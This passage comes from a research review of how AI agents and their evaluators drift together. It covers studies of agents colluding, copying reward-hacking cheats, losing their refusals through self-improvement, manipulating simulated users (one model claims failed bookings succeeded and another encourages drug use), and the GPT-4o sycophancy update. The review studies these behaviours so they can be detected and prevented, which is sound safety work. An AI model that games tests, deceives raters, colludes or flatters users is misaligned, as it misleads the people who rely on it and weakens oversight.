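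| Qwen, original | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen, trained with DPO | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen, trained with GRPO | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

The agents learned a approach that made sense for simple problems and applied it to complex ones. Han and colleagues stress that the trained versions ended up less accurate than the original, but this is weaker evidence than the fall in code use. The percentages are consistent with a test of 157 problems, in which case the final GRPO version solved only eight fewer than the original. Accuracy also fluctuated between rounds.

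They then studied groups of eight agents that chose, over three rounds, whether to collude. If enough of them colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20 percent. If too few did, the colluders lost 20 percent. The capital of those who stayed out didn't change. Colluding therefore pays on average when it has a better than even chance of success. If each of the other seven agents colludes independently with the same probability, the break-even point depends on how many colluders it takes:

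| Colluders needed | Break-even probability for each of the others |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 6 | 64% |
| 8 | 91% |

Collusion tends to succeed and attract imitators when its rate is above the break-even point, and to fail and die out when its rate is below. This fits the experiment, in which collusion grew when it needed two or four agents to succeed and declined when it needed six or eight. In the four-agent case, GRPO training against collusion had cut the initial rate from 76.8 to 35.7 percent, almost exactly the break-even point, so small chance differences in the early rounds could send the group either way. In one run with these trained agents, five colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

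The effects of training lasted better in a bargaining game, where some agents had to push a shared value up and others had to push it down. Over six rounds, the original Qwen model and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly abandoned their assigned sides, while the DPO-trained model rarely did at any stage. Han and colleagues' results suggest that the protection offered by current alignment methods depends on whether the situation rewards breaking the rule, although they conclude that this protection is limited.

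### Side effects of self-improvement

An agent may also lose a quality that its improvement procedure never measures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution when the result is undesirable or harmful, and looks for it in four parts of an agent: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps it follows).

In one test of memory, a coding agent built on a 480-billion-parameter model summarised strategies from three rounds of software repair. Adding these notes to its prompt, with no change to its weights, lowered the share of requests for harmful code that it refused from 99.4 percent to 54.4 percent. Telling the agent to treat the notes as references and make its own decision raised the refusal rate to only 66.9 percent.

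A related experiment gave agents 40 hand-written histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one history, reassuring patients had earned good ratings, and the agent then recommended deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Several leading models chose the harmful action that had worked in the past in more than 60 percent of cases, and none chose it without the history. In a longer simulation, a service agent stayed safe for 50 rounds, gave one unreasonable customer a refund, received a high rating and then began to offer refunds far too freely. Each check used only ten test questions, so the timing of the change is approximate, but the logs support the explanation that the high rating led to it.

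For the workflow, an automatic search spent 20 rounds improving a system's results on programming exercises, and the system's refusal rate for harmful code fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent. The new workflow looked harmless. It made three attempts and picked the best. But Shao and colleagues found that the selection step often picked the more detailed answer, which was also the more harmful one. Most of the drop in refusals could have happened without the model itself becoming more willing to help. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3 percent of the time, all three refuse only 4.8 percent of the time.

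The evidence on tools is harder to interpret. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent could write a tool for a harmless job and reuse it for one with a security risk. Averaged over eight models, the second job went wrong 65.5 percent of the time. The tool was faulty in roughly half of these failures, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly. However, an agent that wrote a new tool for the second job might make the same mistakes, so the figure doesn't show that reuse caused the failures. Agents were also bad at spotting malicious code in projects from the internet. The best of six models refused 7.3 percent of 371 such samples, but an explicit instruction to check for danger raised this to 69 percent.

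Finally, Shao and colleagues tested models before and after training on tasks the models had written themselves. Models trained with Absolute Zero became less safe on every safety test in the study, even though their training data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, unlike the service agent's sudden change. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

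These procedures optimised for working code or good ratings. None was designed to remove refusals, but nothing corrected the agent when it moved away from safe behaviour.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can pass on shortcuts too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. They were told not to write code to suit particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it got past the faulty test anyway, for example by making its program return the wrong answer for that one input.

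When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Cheating could also start without an example. Of 68 single agents that read one sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

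To separate the effect of the label from that of the code, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its description in the record. When it was described as accepted, 96 percent of agents copied it. With an added note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, 68 percent still did. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents seem to treat the "accepted" label as permission, but they can copy the method from the code even without it. Removing a rejected cheat from the record might therefore prevent more copying than marking it as rejected, but Vaid did not test this.

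The order of events also mattered. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82 percent copied one labeled as accepted in the record.

In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds, but only to 12 percent when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest 2 percent. Imitation may not explain all of this difference, because agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so whether cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

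Whether an agent cheats also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that the test would accept, it reported the faulty test instead.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on 70 percent of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. The effect mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, where the rates were 39 and 32 percent. Training the next model on accepted work could make the change permanent, but Vaid leaves that question open.

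### Which of these cases are co-adaptation

Few of these experiments would pass the freeze test for co-adaptation, and none includes an evaluator that learns from the agent.

| Experiment | What changes | What stays fixed | Co-adaptation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, code use | The agent's history | Problems, costs and rewards | No |
| Han and colleagues, collusion | The shared history that guides all eight agents | Rules and payoffs | Between agents, for the length of a game |
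| Shao and colleagues, memory, tools and workflow | The agent | Tasks and the measure of success | No |
| Shao and colleagues, training on self-made tasks | The model and its tasks | The method of checking answers | Likely from the design, but not tested |
| Vaid, records written in advance | The agent's behaviour within a conversation | The record and the acceptance rule | No |
| Vaid, live teams and networks | The agents' work, which others then read | Weights and the acceptance rule | Between agents, while they work on one problem |

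In the collusion game, replacing one agent with a copy that always refused would change the history the others see, which would probably change their later choices. The same is true of a live team in Vaid's experiments. But Zong and colleagues require lasting updates, and a history that lasts three rounds meets that requirement only for those rounds.

Absolute Zero comes closest to a co-adapting training loop, because the model's current ability influences which problems it sets, and those problems train the next version. But Shao and colleagues compared models only before and after training, and did not compare the loop with one that had fixed tasks, so the loss of safety could be a side effect of any long training run on code.

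These experiments therefore show that serious drift can occur when only one side adapts, but not that co-adaptation makes it worse. The evidence for that comes from systems that let the evaluator change, such as DecoEvo, where choosing rubric writers by the scores they gave usually did more harm than keeping one writer fixed.

### Is updating the evaluator a cure?

The survey of reward hacking by Wang and colleagues recommends updating the evaluator along with the policy so that it keeps up with new kinds of output, but warns that if the two adapt closely to each other without outside evidence, both can settle on the same shortcuts. It cites *URPO*, which trains a single model as both policy and reward model. Reward signals generated entirely by that model often failed to produce a reliable judge, so human preference data was still necessary.

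Part of the disagreement is about what "updating" means. Retraining an evaluator on the policy's latest outputs increases *c* in the two-number model if the new labels come from people or a reliable rule, but increases only *b* if they come from the policy or the evaluator itself.

Most of the successes described earlier relied on labels. Cooper used a rule and reference answers, and Wolf and colleagues used a simulated labeller with a constant standard. DecoEvo had no reference labels, but it performed well only with its audits. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model is a partial exception, since its judgement kept improving for two rounds without new human examples of judging. Updating without outside evidence therefore risks shared shortcuts, but they don't always appear within a few rounds.

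Wang and colleagues suggest adversarial training as a further safeguard. In *APO*, for example, the reward model and the policy play a game against each other, and the reward model adapts to the policy's latest exploits without new human labels each time. This should make shared shortcuts less stable, because the evaluator's objective favours breaking them. But adversarial training doesn't give the evaluator a standard for good work. It can produce cycles, as in the game *xy*, and an evaluator that learns to mark down whatever the policy writes will also mark down real improvements. Similarly, the Red Queen reviewer that trained against AI-written papers also became harsher on good papers by humans. Training a policy against a monitor can also make the monitor less informative, because the policy is rewarded as much for escaping detection as for behaving better.

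The broader literature supports using outside evidence to judge success more than it supports any particular schedule of updates. *Agentic Evolution*, a survey of roughly 300 papers by Microsoft's Sico Team, finds that the strongest results for autonomous improvement occur when a deterministic check, independent of the system, decides what counts as success. When systems rely on their own judgement or other proxies, gains shrink and performance can eventually decline.

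For tasks without such a check, the survey argues that reliable improvement depends on people, but it questions whether their judgement is an independent reference point. It reviews nearly 100 studies from psychology, education and economics and concludes that unstructured use of AI can weaken people's ability to evaluate work for themselves, often without their noticing. The effect varies with the task and the system's design.

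The two-number model gives a sense of what this would cost. Suppose the labels no longer pull the evaluator towards *g*, but towards a point that lies a fraction *m* of the way from *g* to the policy's current behaviour. The anchor's effective pull falls from *c* to *c*(1 − *m*), and a constant push now leaves an error of

$$e - g = \frac{d}{c\,(1 - m)}$$

In the earlier example, the push of −0.01 left the policy and evaluator at 0.8. If the labellers' standards have moved halfway towards the policy, the same push leaves the policy and evaluator at 0.6. If their standards have moved all the way, the labels no longer pull towards the goal. Labels collected before the agent came into use avoid this problem, but they don't cover the new kinds of output on which evaluators most often fail. New labels from people who don't work with the agent would avoid the problem and cover those outputs, but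 such people may be hard to find in a field where everyone uses similar agents.

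## When an agent can influence the reward it learns

In the two-number model, the policy and evaluator drifted away from the goal although neither gained anything by it. The problem is different when an agent can get more reward by altering its evaluator. If a writing agent can make its reviewers more lenient, and training credits it with the resulting higher scores, training favours whatever made them lenient. The scores may look the same in both cases, but an anchor is a weaker remedy in the second because the agent may also gain by influencing the people who supply the labels.

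### A child who asks which career to value

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study an agent that learns its reward function while already trying to maximise it. Their main example is a child who asks one parent which career to value and treats the answer as final. Success is easier in banking in this example, so the child earns a reward of 10 if the parent says "banker" and 1 if the parent says "doctor". The child chooses only which parent to ask, and the value of each choice depends on the answer the child expects.

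| What the child expects | Average reward from asking the mother | Average reward from asking the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

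In the last row, the child chooses its own career by choosing whom to ask. Learning is riggable when the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. It is unriggable if the average

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{R} P(R \mid h)\, R$$

is the same for every policy π, both at the start and from any later point. Here *h* is a complete history of actions and observations, and *P*(*R* | *h*) is the probability that the agent adopts reward function *R* after that history. In the first two rows, the average is half banker and half doctor whichever parent the child asks.

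Learning is uninfluenceable if it meets a stricter condition:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

where μ stands for a possible state of the world. The world settles which reward function is right, and the agent's history only provides evidence about which world it is in. The first row meets this condition, because either parent reveals whether the child is in the banker world or the doctor world.

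No assignment of careers to worlds fits the second row. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of "banker", so banking has to be the right career. A child who asks the father in that same world becomes certain of "doctor", so banking has to be wrong. The child's choice of which parent to ask therefore helps determine the answer.

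That can do harm, although it does none in the table, where both choices yield 5.5. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides its colour, and it earns 1 if that colour wins. Before the toss, it may reverse the reward, so that it earns 1 if its opponent wins. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does better by reversing the reward, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

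A riggable process can lead an agent to act in a way that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose that in the last row of the table, asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever the career. The child still asks her, because it gets 9 points that way and only 1 by asking the father. But asking the father would have given it 10 points instead of 9 under the banker reward function, and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor one. The child gives up a point under both reward functions in order to choose which one it learns. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never does this if the process is unriggable, and that for every riggable process there is some relabelling of the reward functions under which it does.

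Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of worlds, that gives the same probabilities of observations and the same expected reward function after every history. In the second row, for example, suppose the right reward is 1.5 × banker − 0.5 × doctor in the world where both parents would say "banker", and an equal mixture of the banker and doctor rewards where they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from the mother could be in either kind of world, and the two rewards average to the banker reward.

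The original and rebuilt processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, so the chess agent would reverse its reward under the rebuilt one too. A proof that a learning process is uninfluenceable is therefore reassuring only if the process assigns each world a reward that the designers would choose.

### Asking what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues' fix works for any learning process. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward is written on a note in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the note itself. If the instruction instead refers to what the note would have said had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by forging it.

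More generally, the designers pick a default policy, $\pi_0$, and the agent pursues the reward function that it would have learned by following that policy:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

They tested this on a grid of 12 squares. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. Each step carries a penalty of 0.1. If an agent asks neither parent, it values the two careers equally. The default policy is to visit the mother, so the counterfactual agent always pursues the career she would name. Her answer also determines the true scores for both agents.

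| What the agent expects | What the ordinary agent does | Score by its own reckoning | True score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
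| The parents agree | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say, but her answer counts only after the agent visits her. In the second row, the agent avoids asking a question because it knows that hearing the answer would commit it to the harder career.

The counterfactual agent's advantage depends partly on how the experiment defines success, since the mother's answer is both the agent's target and the standard for scoring it. The method stops the agent from influencing its reward, but the designers still have to choose a good default and define terms such as "ask" and "parent" precisely enough that the agent can't satisfy them in an unintended way. The agent must also work out what would have happened in a situation that never occurred.

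The greatest practical difficulty is that people usually want to correct a reward function after seeing what the agent does with it. Armstrong and colleagues warn that any process that allows this while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. That would include most loops in which a team keeps collecting new human labels. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether a compromise could be nearly unriggable and still allow corrections.

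### Models that change their own training data

The child plans for how its reward will change. GRPO doesn't directly train a model to do this, because it scores each attempt with the current reward model and gives no credit for the attempt's effect on later reward models. But the attempts can change the data that later reward models learn from.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models with this kind of effect. If a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default, for example, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Let θ describe the model, and let *D*(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using it. Retraining fits each new model to the data that the last one produced:

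$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

where ℓ is the model's loss on a piece of data *Z*. In one of their simplest cases, the model predicts a single number θ, and the outcome is then always 1 + *k*θ. With squared error as the loss, the best new prediction is the outcome just observed, so $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + k\theta_t$.

| Round | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.5 |
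|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 4 | 8.125 |
| Eventually | 2 | No limit | No limit |

Each round of retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from 1/(1 − *k*) by *k*. If *k* is between 0 and 1, the distance shrinks and the prediction converges to 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* exceeds 1, the distance grows. When *k* = 1.5, for example, retraining leaves a prediction of exactly −2 unchanged but moves any other prediction further from −2. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, for a loss with enough curvature, retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

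They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produces gives back the same model. With *k* = 0.5, the stable prediction of 2 is perfectly accurate, but the outcome would have been 1 if the model had predicted zero. If the number measured how much flattery users expect from a chatbot, retraining would have doubled that expectation, and the retrained model would then have predicted it without error.

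Another of their examples shows that a stable model isn't always the most accurate one either. A coin has a known feature *x*, which is +1 or −1. The model predicts that the chance of heads is 0.5 + θ*x*, and its prediction affects the true chance, which is 0.5 + (μ + εθ)*x*. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25.

| | θ | Predicted chance of heads when *x* = +1 | True chance | Average squared error |
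|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Model with the lowest error | 0.400 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The second model's predictions are exaggerated. They match the coin's actual odds less closely, but they also make the coin more predictable, and the gain outweighs the loss. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this model because each round treats the data as fixed. A training method that accounted for the model's effect on the data would find it, and would reward the model for pushing the world towards its own predictions. The two models are similar when the influence is weak, so the distinction matters most for systems that strongly affect the people or things they predict.

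### How training can reward the shift

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study which training methods exploit auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's data that the algorithm itself causes. For example, a news recommender rewarded for predicting clicks can improve its predictions or make its readers more predictable. It has an incentive to do the latter whenever that would increase its reward. The paper calls such an incentive revealed if the training method would learn to act on it, and hidden otherwise.

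In one of their tests, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should always defect, and with basic training it did.

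They then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward stayed the same, but many agents now cooperated, especially in large populations. Selection favoured agents that had cooperated in earlier rounds because they were in a better position when the agents were compared.

Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed the test in three of five runs, even without selection over a longer period. In those runs, agents cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time, although they had no incentive to look ahead. Because an agent tends to repeat its last move, good rewards kept arriving when it was cooperating, and it credited them to its current move.

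Co-adapting loops often include a similar layer of selection. Suppose a team trains ten policies, each with its own reward model, and keeps the pair with the highest reward. If one policy happens to make its reward model more lenient, the team is likely to keep that pair, even though GRPO never rewarded the policy for doing so. Comparing all ten policies with an evaluator that none of them has influenced would remove this advantage.

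Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. With population-based training, it became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. In the simulation, promoting a topic always increases users' interest in it, so the experiment shows that selection can amplify a shift, but not how large the shift would be with real readers. As a remedy, they proposed moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each inherits the effects of another's actions. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well for the recommender.

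### Rewards that depend on changing people

When people are the evaluator, the agent may change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this action at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same action at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so the best policy by this measure is to convert him whenever the period is longer than two steps.

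Planning over a shorter period would protect Bob, but it gives the system a stronger incentive to use other kinds of influence. Clickbait, for example, gets attention immediately but loses trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it, while one that looks further may not. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count and find a weakness in each.

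| Preferences that score the agent's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at the time of each action | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Rewards any change that leaves the person satisfied |
| The person's at the start | Can lock in preferences that the person would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping the person to improve on them |
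| The person's at the time, with no influence allowed | May leave the agent unable to do anything useful |
| The person's at the time, ignoring the future | Still rewards clickbait |
| One set that the designers consider correct | The designers have to know which set that is |
| Every set the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing satisfies them all |

They see the usual form of RLHF as closest to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. Retraining the reward model doesn't necessarily help, because once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will tell the system that he wants more of the same.

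Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model learns to exploit the people who rate it. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users could not see the errors and rated it lower when it admitted them. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted approval.

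The chatbot gave harmful answers even when only 2 percent of users rewarded them, and it behaved normally with the rest. The descriptions of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to pick out than they might be in reality. Adding safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

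Fixed models simulated the users, so the users' preferences didn't change between training rounds. The experiment shows that training can reward an agent for influencing a rating, but not that the agent and its users co-adapt.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a system and its users' preferences changing together. In the model, users choose among the system's outputs, the next version trains on their choices, and the users' preferences then move towards the average of what the new version produces. If the system trains only on these choices, any type of output with a large enough head start takes over completely. If enough of the training data comes from a fixed outside source, the system and its users reach the same end point wherever they start.

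An experiment tested this with an image generator and simulated users. When the users began with a preference for aeroplanes, aeroplanes rose from about 10 percent of the images to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When they began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real images made up 90 percent of the training data, all ten categories stayed near their original shares.

We can learn little from these results about the effect of changing preferences. The users moved only 1 percent of the way towards the system's output each round, so they had barely changed after 20 rounds, and a fixed preference for aeroplanes would probably have had the same effect. The theorem also doesn't cover the successful runs. At the selection strength used in the experiment, it guarantees a single end point only if fewer than one training image in ten billion comes from the system. Wei and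 colleagues note that this bound reflects the worst case.

Their end point isn't necessarily good. When the system stops changing, the users' preferences match its average output, so whoever picks the outside data also helps decide what users come to want.

### When influence is legitimate

One objection to making a learned reward impossible to influence is that people learn. A good teacher changes what students value, and a good argument ought to change a reader's mind. Designers also couldn't correct such a reward if they realised, after watching the agent, that they had asked for the wrong thing.

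Krueger and colleagues accept that people's preferences should be free to change in response to good arguments and evidence. They reply that designers can remove the agent's incentive to change these preferences without giving it an incentive to keep them the same. A tutor whose reward doesn't depend on what its students come to like may still change their tastes, but it gains no reward by doing so.

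That doesn't help when influence is the purpose of the system, as in education or therapy. For these cases, Carroll and colleagues propose the rule in the last row of the table. An agent may influence someone only if every version of that person who could result would rate its behaviour at least as highly as its doing nothing:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

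Here θ is one of the person's possible states of mind, *EU* is the expected total reward as judged in that state, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the agent picks one that can't be improved for one state of mind without making it worse for another. The rule allows a therapist to help a patient if the patient would approve both before and after. It forbids converting Bob, but it would also forbid a course that someone hates at first and is later grateful for, if their earlier self would rather have been left alone.

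If Bob's example involved a language course that he dreads and then loves, instead of conspiracy theories, the numbers could be the same, so the mathematics alone can't distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers have to either make some moral judgements about which influence is acceptable or settle for a very cautious system. They are cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a general theory of how to do it.

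### The ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case in a widely used product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. This is an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the ratings removed, so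 it is unknown how much the ratings contributed.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. Most of OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small user trial also went well, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI released the model even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off.

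For the loop to be closed, three things would have to happen:

1. Users' ratings change the model. By OpenAI's account, they did.
2. The changed model alters how users rate it, or what they want. More agreeable answers may well have earned better ratings, but OpenAI gives no evidence that users' preferences changed.
3. Those new ratings train a later version. OpenAI doesn't report this, and its response was to go back to an earlier version.

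The case therefore supports the claim that user ratings are a poor proxy and that training on them can make a model worse. It isn't evidence of co-adaptation, or of a model learning to change its users, because a model can earn more approval by telling people what they already want to hear. OpenAI's first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, did acknowledge that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

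Sycophancy has outlasted that update. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to disagree with users when it has good reason to. Neither report gives an estimate of how much of the problem comes from training on user ratings.

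Training on feedback from real users is also becoming more common, as *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) notes. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes a system that learns from what shoppers do and from the instructions they give in conversation. If its developers keep retraining it on data from customers whose habits it has already changed, it will meet all three conditions. A rise in purchases could then mean that the agent had become better at finding what people want, or that its recommendations had changed what they want.

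## How to test a co-adapting system for drift

When an agent and its evaluator have both changed, a higher score may mean that the agent has improved, that the evaluator now gives the same work a higher score, or both. A reviewer can start to separate these causes using saved versions of the agent and evaluator, without new training or labels. The later checks take more resources, but reviewers need them to answer questions that they can't answer with saved versions.

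### Scoring old and new agents with old and new evaluators

Suppose a team reports that its agent's average score rose from 50 to 80 over a training run in which the evaluator also changed. A reviewer gives the old and new agents the same tasks, then has the old and new evaluators each score both sets of work.

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Effect of changing the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
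| Old agent | 50 | 72 | +22 |
| New agent | 55 | 80 | +25 |
| Effect of changing the agent | +5 | +8 | |

The new evaluator gives the old agent 22 points more for the same work. So 22 to 25 points of the reported 30-point rise come from more lenient scoring, and only 5 to 8 from the agent. The split isn't exact because the new evaluator scores the two agents further apart than the old one does. It may have learned to detect an improvement that the old one did not, or to favour the new agent's habits.

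The table can't show that the remaining 5 to 8 points are a real improvement. The agent may have learned to exploit a weakness that both evaluators share, and with 200 pass-or-fail tasks, a difference of 5 points is only about one standard error. If the new agent scored lower than the old one under the old evaluator but higher under the new one, the reviewer would need outside evidence to tell whether the new evaluator had corrected a mistake or drifted along with the agent.

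The idea comes from research on competing populations. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) describes the CIAO ("current individual versus ancestral opponent") method, which Cliff and Miller introduced in 1995 for simulated pursuers and evaders. After a run, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from every earlier generation, and each result is shown as a shaded cell in a grid. Steady progress produces a smooth gradient, because individuals win by more against older opponents. Regular cycling produces diagonal bands, because an individual beats recent opponents but loses to some older ones.

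The length game described earlier would produce such bands. When the policy's answers are longest, the evaluator from 16 rounds earlier scores them high and the one from 47 rounds earlier scores them low.

Real grids are often harder to read. Of the 22 published plots that Cartlidge and Bullock found, eight showed progress, four showed none, ten had an irregular patchwork like tartan, and none had regular bands. In their experiments with rock-paper-scissors, irregular cycling and random change both produced the patchwork. A team that finds this pattern has reason to doubt that its agent is improving steadily, but needs a more specific measure, such as answer length over time, to find out what is happening instead.

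Comparing an agent only with earlier opponents also leaves out how it performs against later ones. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) distinguishes historical progress, which is improvement against earlier opponents, from global progress, which also counts later ones. The Master Tournament, described in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015), tests both by matching the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of all generations. With ten saved agents and ten saved evaluators, this gives 100 average scores, but each agent needs to produce only one set of outputs because every evaluator can score the same set. The review also warns against using old opponents too heavily in training, since this increasingly rewards strategies that work against ancestors instead of current opponents.

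### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

The latest reward model may be a poor guide to the intended goal even if every saved evaluator ranks the latest agent highest. The agent learned from a series of reward models and may have learned its good behaviour from earlier ones. To test the latest reward model alone, a reviewer can freeze it and use it to train a new policy from scratch. For a language model, that usually means starting from the version before reinforcement learning.

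McKinney, Krueger and colleagues ran this test in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), using HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a known true reward. They first trained an agent and its reward model together on simulated preferences. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the agent trained between rounds of labelling, so its total training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each setting, they produced ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. More training between rounds made the original agent better by the true reward but made the new agents worse.

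McKinney and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the labelled examples. With long gaps between collections, the agent was already good when it produced most of the clips for comparison. The reward model learned to tell very good running from good running, but it had few examples of the improvement from bad to good that a new agent has to make first. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it separately, and they found no such effect of longer training in a small gridworld.

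A different problem appeared in the gridworld, which has two rooms joined by a doorway and rewards the agent for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely entered the outer room, so the reward model had few examples from it and sometimes assigned it a high reward by accident. Some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with a true score near zero. When the researchers trained five reward networks and averaged their outputs, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The networks made different errors, so averaging reduced the falsely high rewards. Averaging hardly changed the original agents' results, so a team that looked only at those would have missed the benefit.

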